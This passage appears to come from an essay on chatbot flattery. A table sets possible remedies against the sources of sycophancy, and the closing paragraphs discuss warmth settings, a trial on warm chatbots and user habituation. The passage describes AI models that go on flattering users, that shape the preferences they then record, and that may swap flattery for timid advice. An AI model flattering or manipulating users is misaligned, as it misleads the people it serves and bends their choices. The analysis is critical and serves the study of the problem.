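| The company's interest | Good match: managers have less reason to choose the clingier version | Flattery may return with the next release if it still pays | The company may choose the most flattering questions | The company may bury the switch |
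| A trained disposition | The existing model goes on flattering | Good match, for the kinds of flattery that the tests cover | May replace flattery with a new habit, such as timid advice | Helps only users who notice the problem |
| A passing wish that the user later regrets | She can still ask for praise and get it | Helps her, but may take away warmth that others knowingly want | Good match, if those who left also answer | Good match, if she chooses beforehand |
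| A wish that the product helped to create | Slows the growth of the wish but doesn't undo it | A sudden change can feel like a loss | Records approval that the product has shaped | Treats the product's effect as a free choice |

The mismatch in the bottom right corner is easy to mistake for respect for users' choices. Suppose a company gives everyone a very warm chatbot for a year and then adds a warmth setting. Most users leave it on high, and the company announces that people prefer warmth. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that using a warm chatbot makes people keener on AI companionship, so some of those users might have chosen differently a year earlier.

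Removing the warmth abruptly would be a poor remedy too, as the reaction to GPT-4o's retirement showed. The company could start new users at a moderate level of warmth, which participants in that trial liked best, and let them choose their own level before a habit forms. Existing users could try a less warm version for a few weeks before deciding, so that those who went back to the warm one would at least have compared the two.
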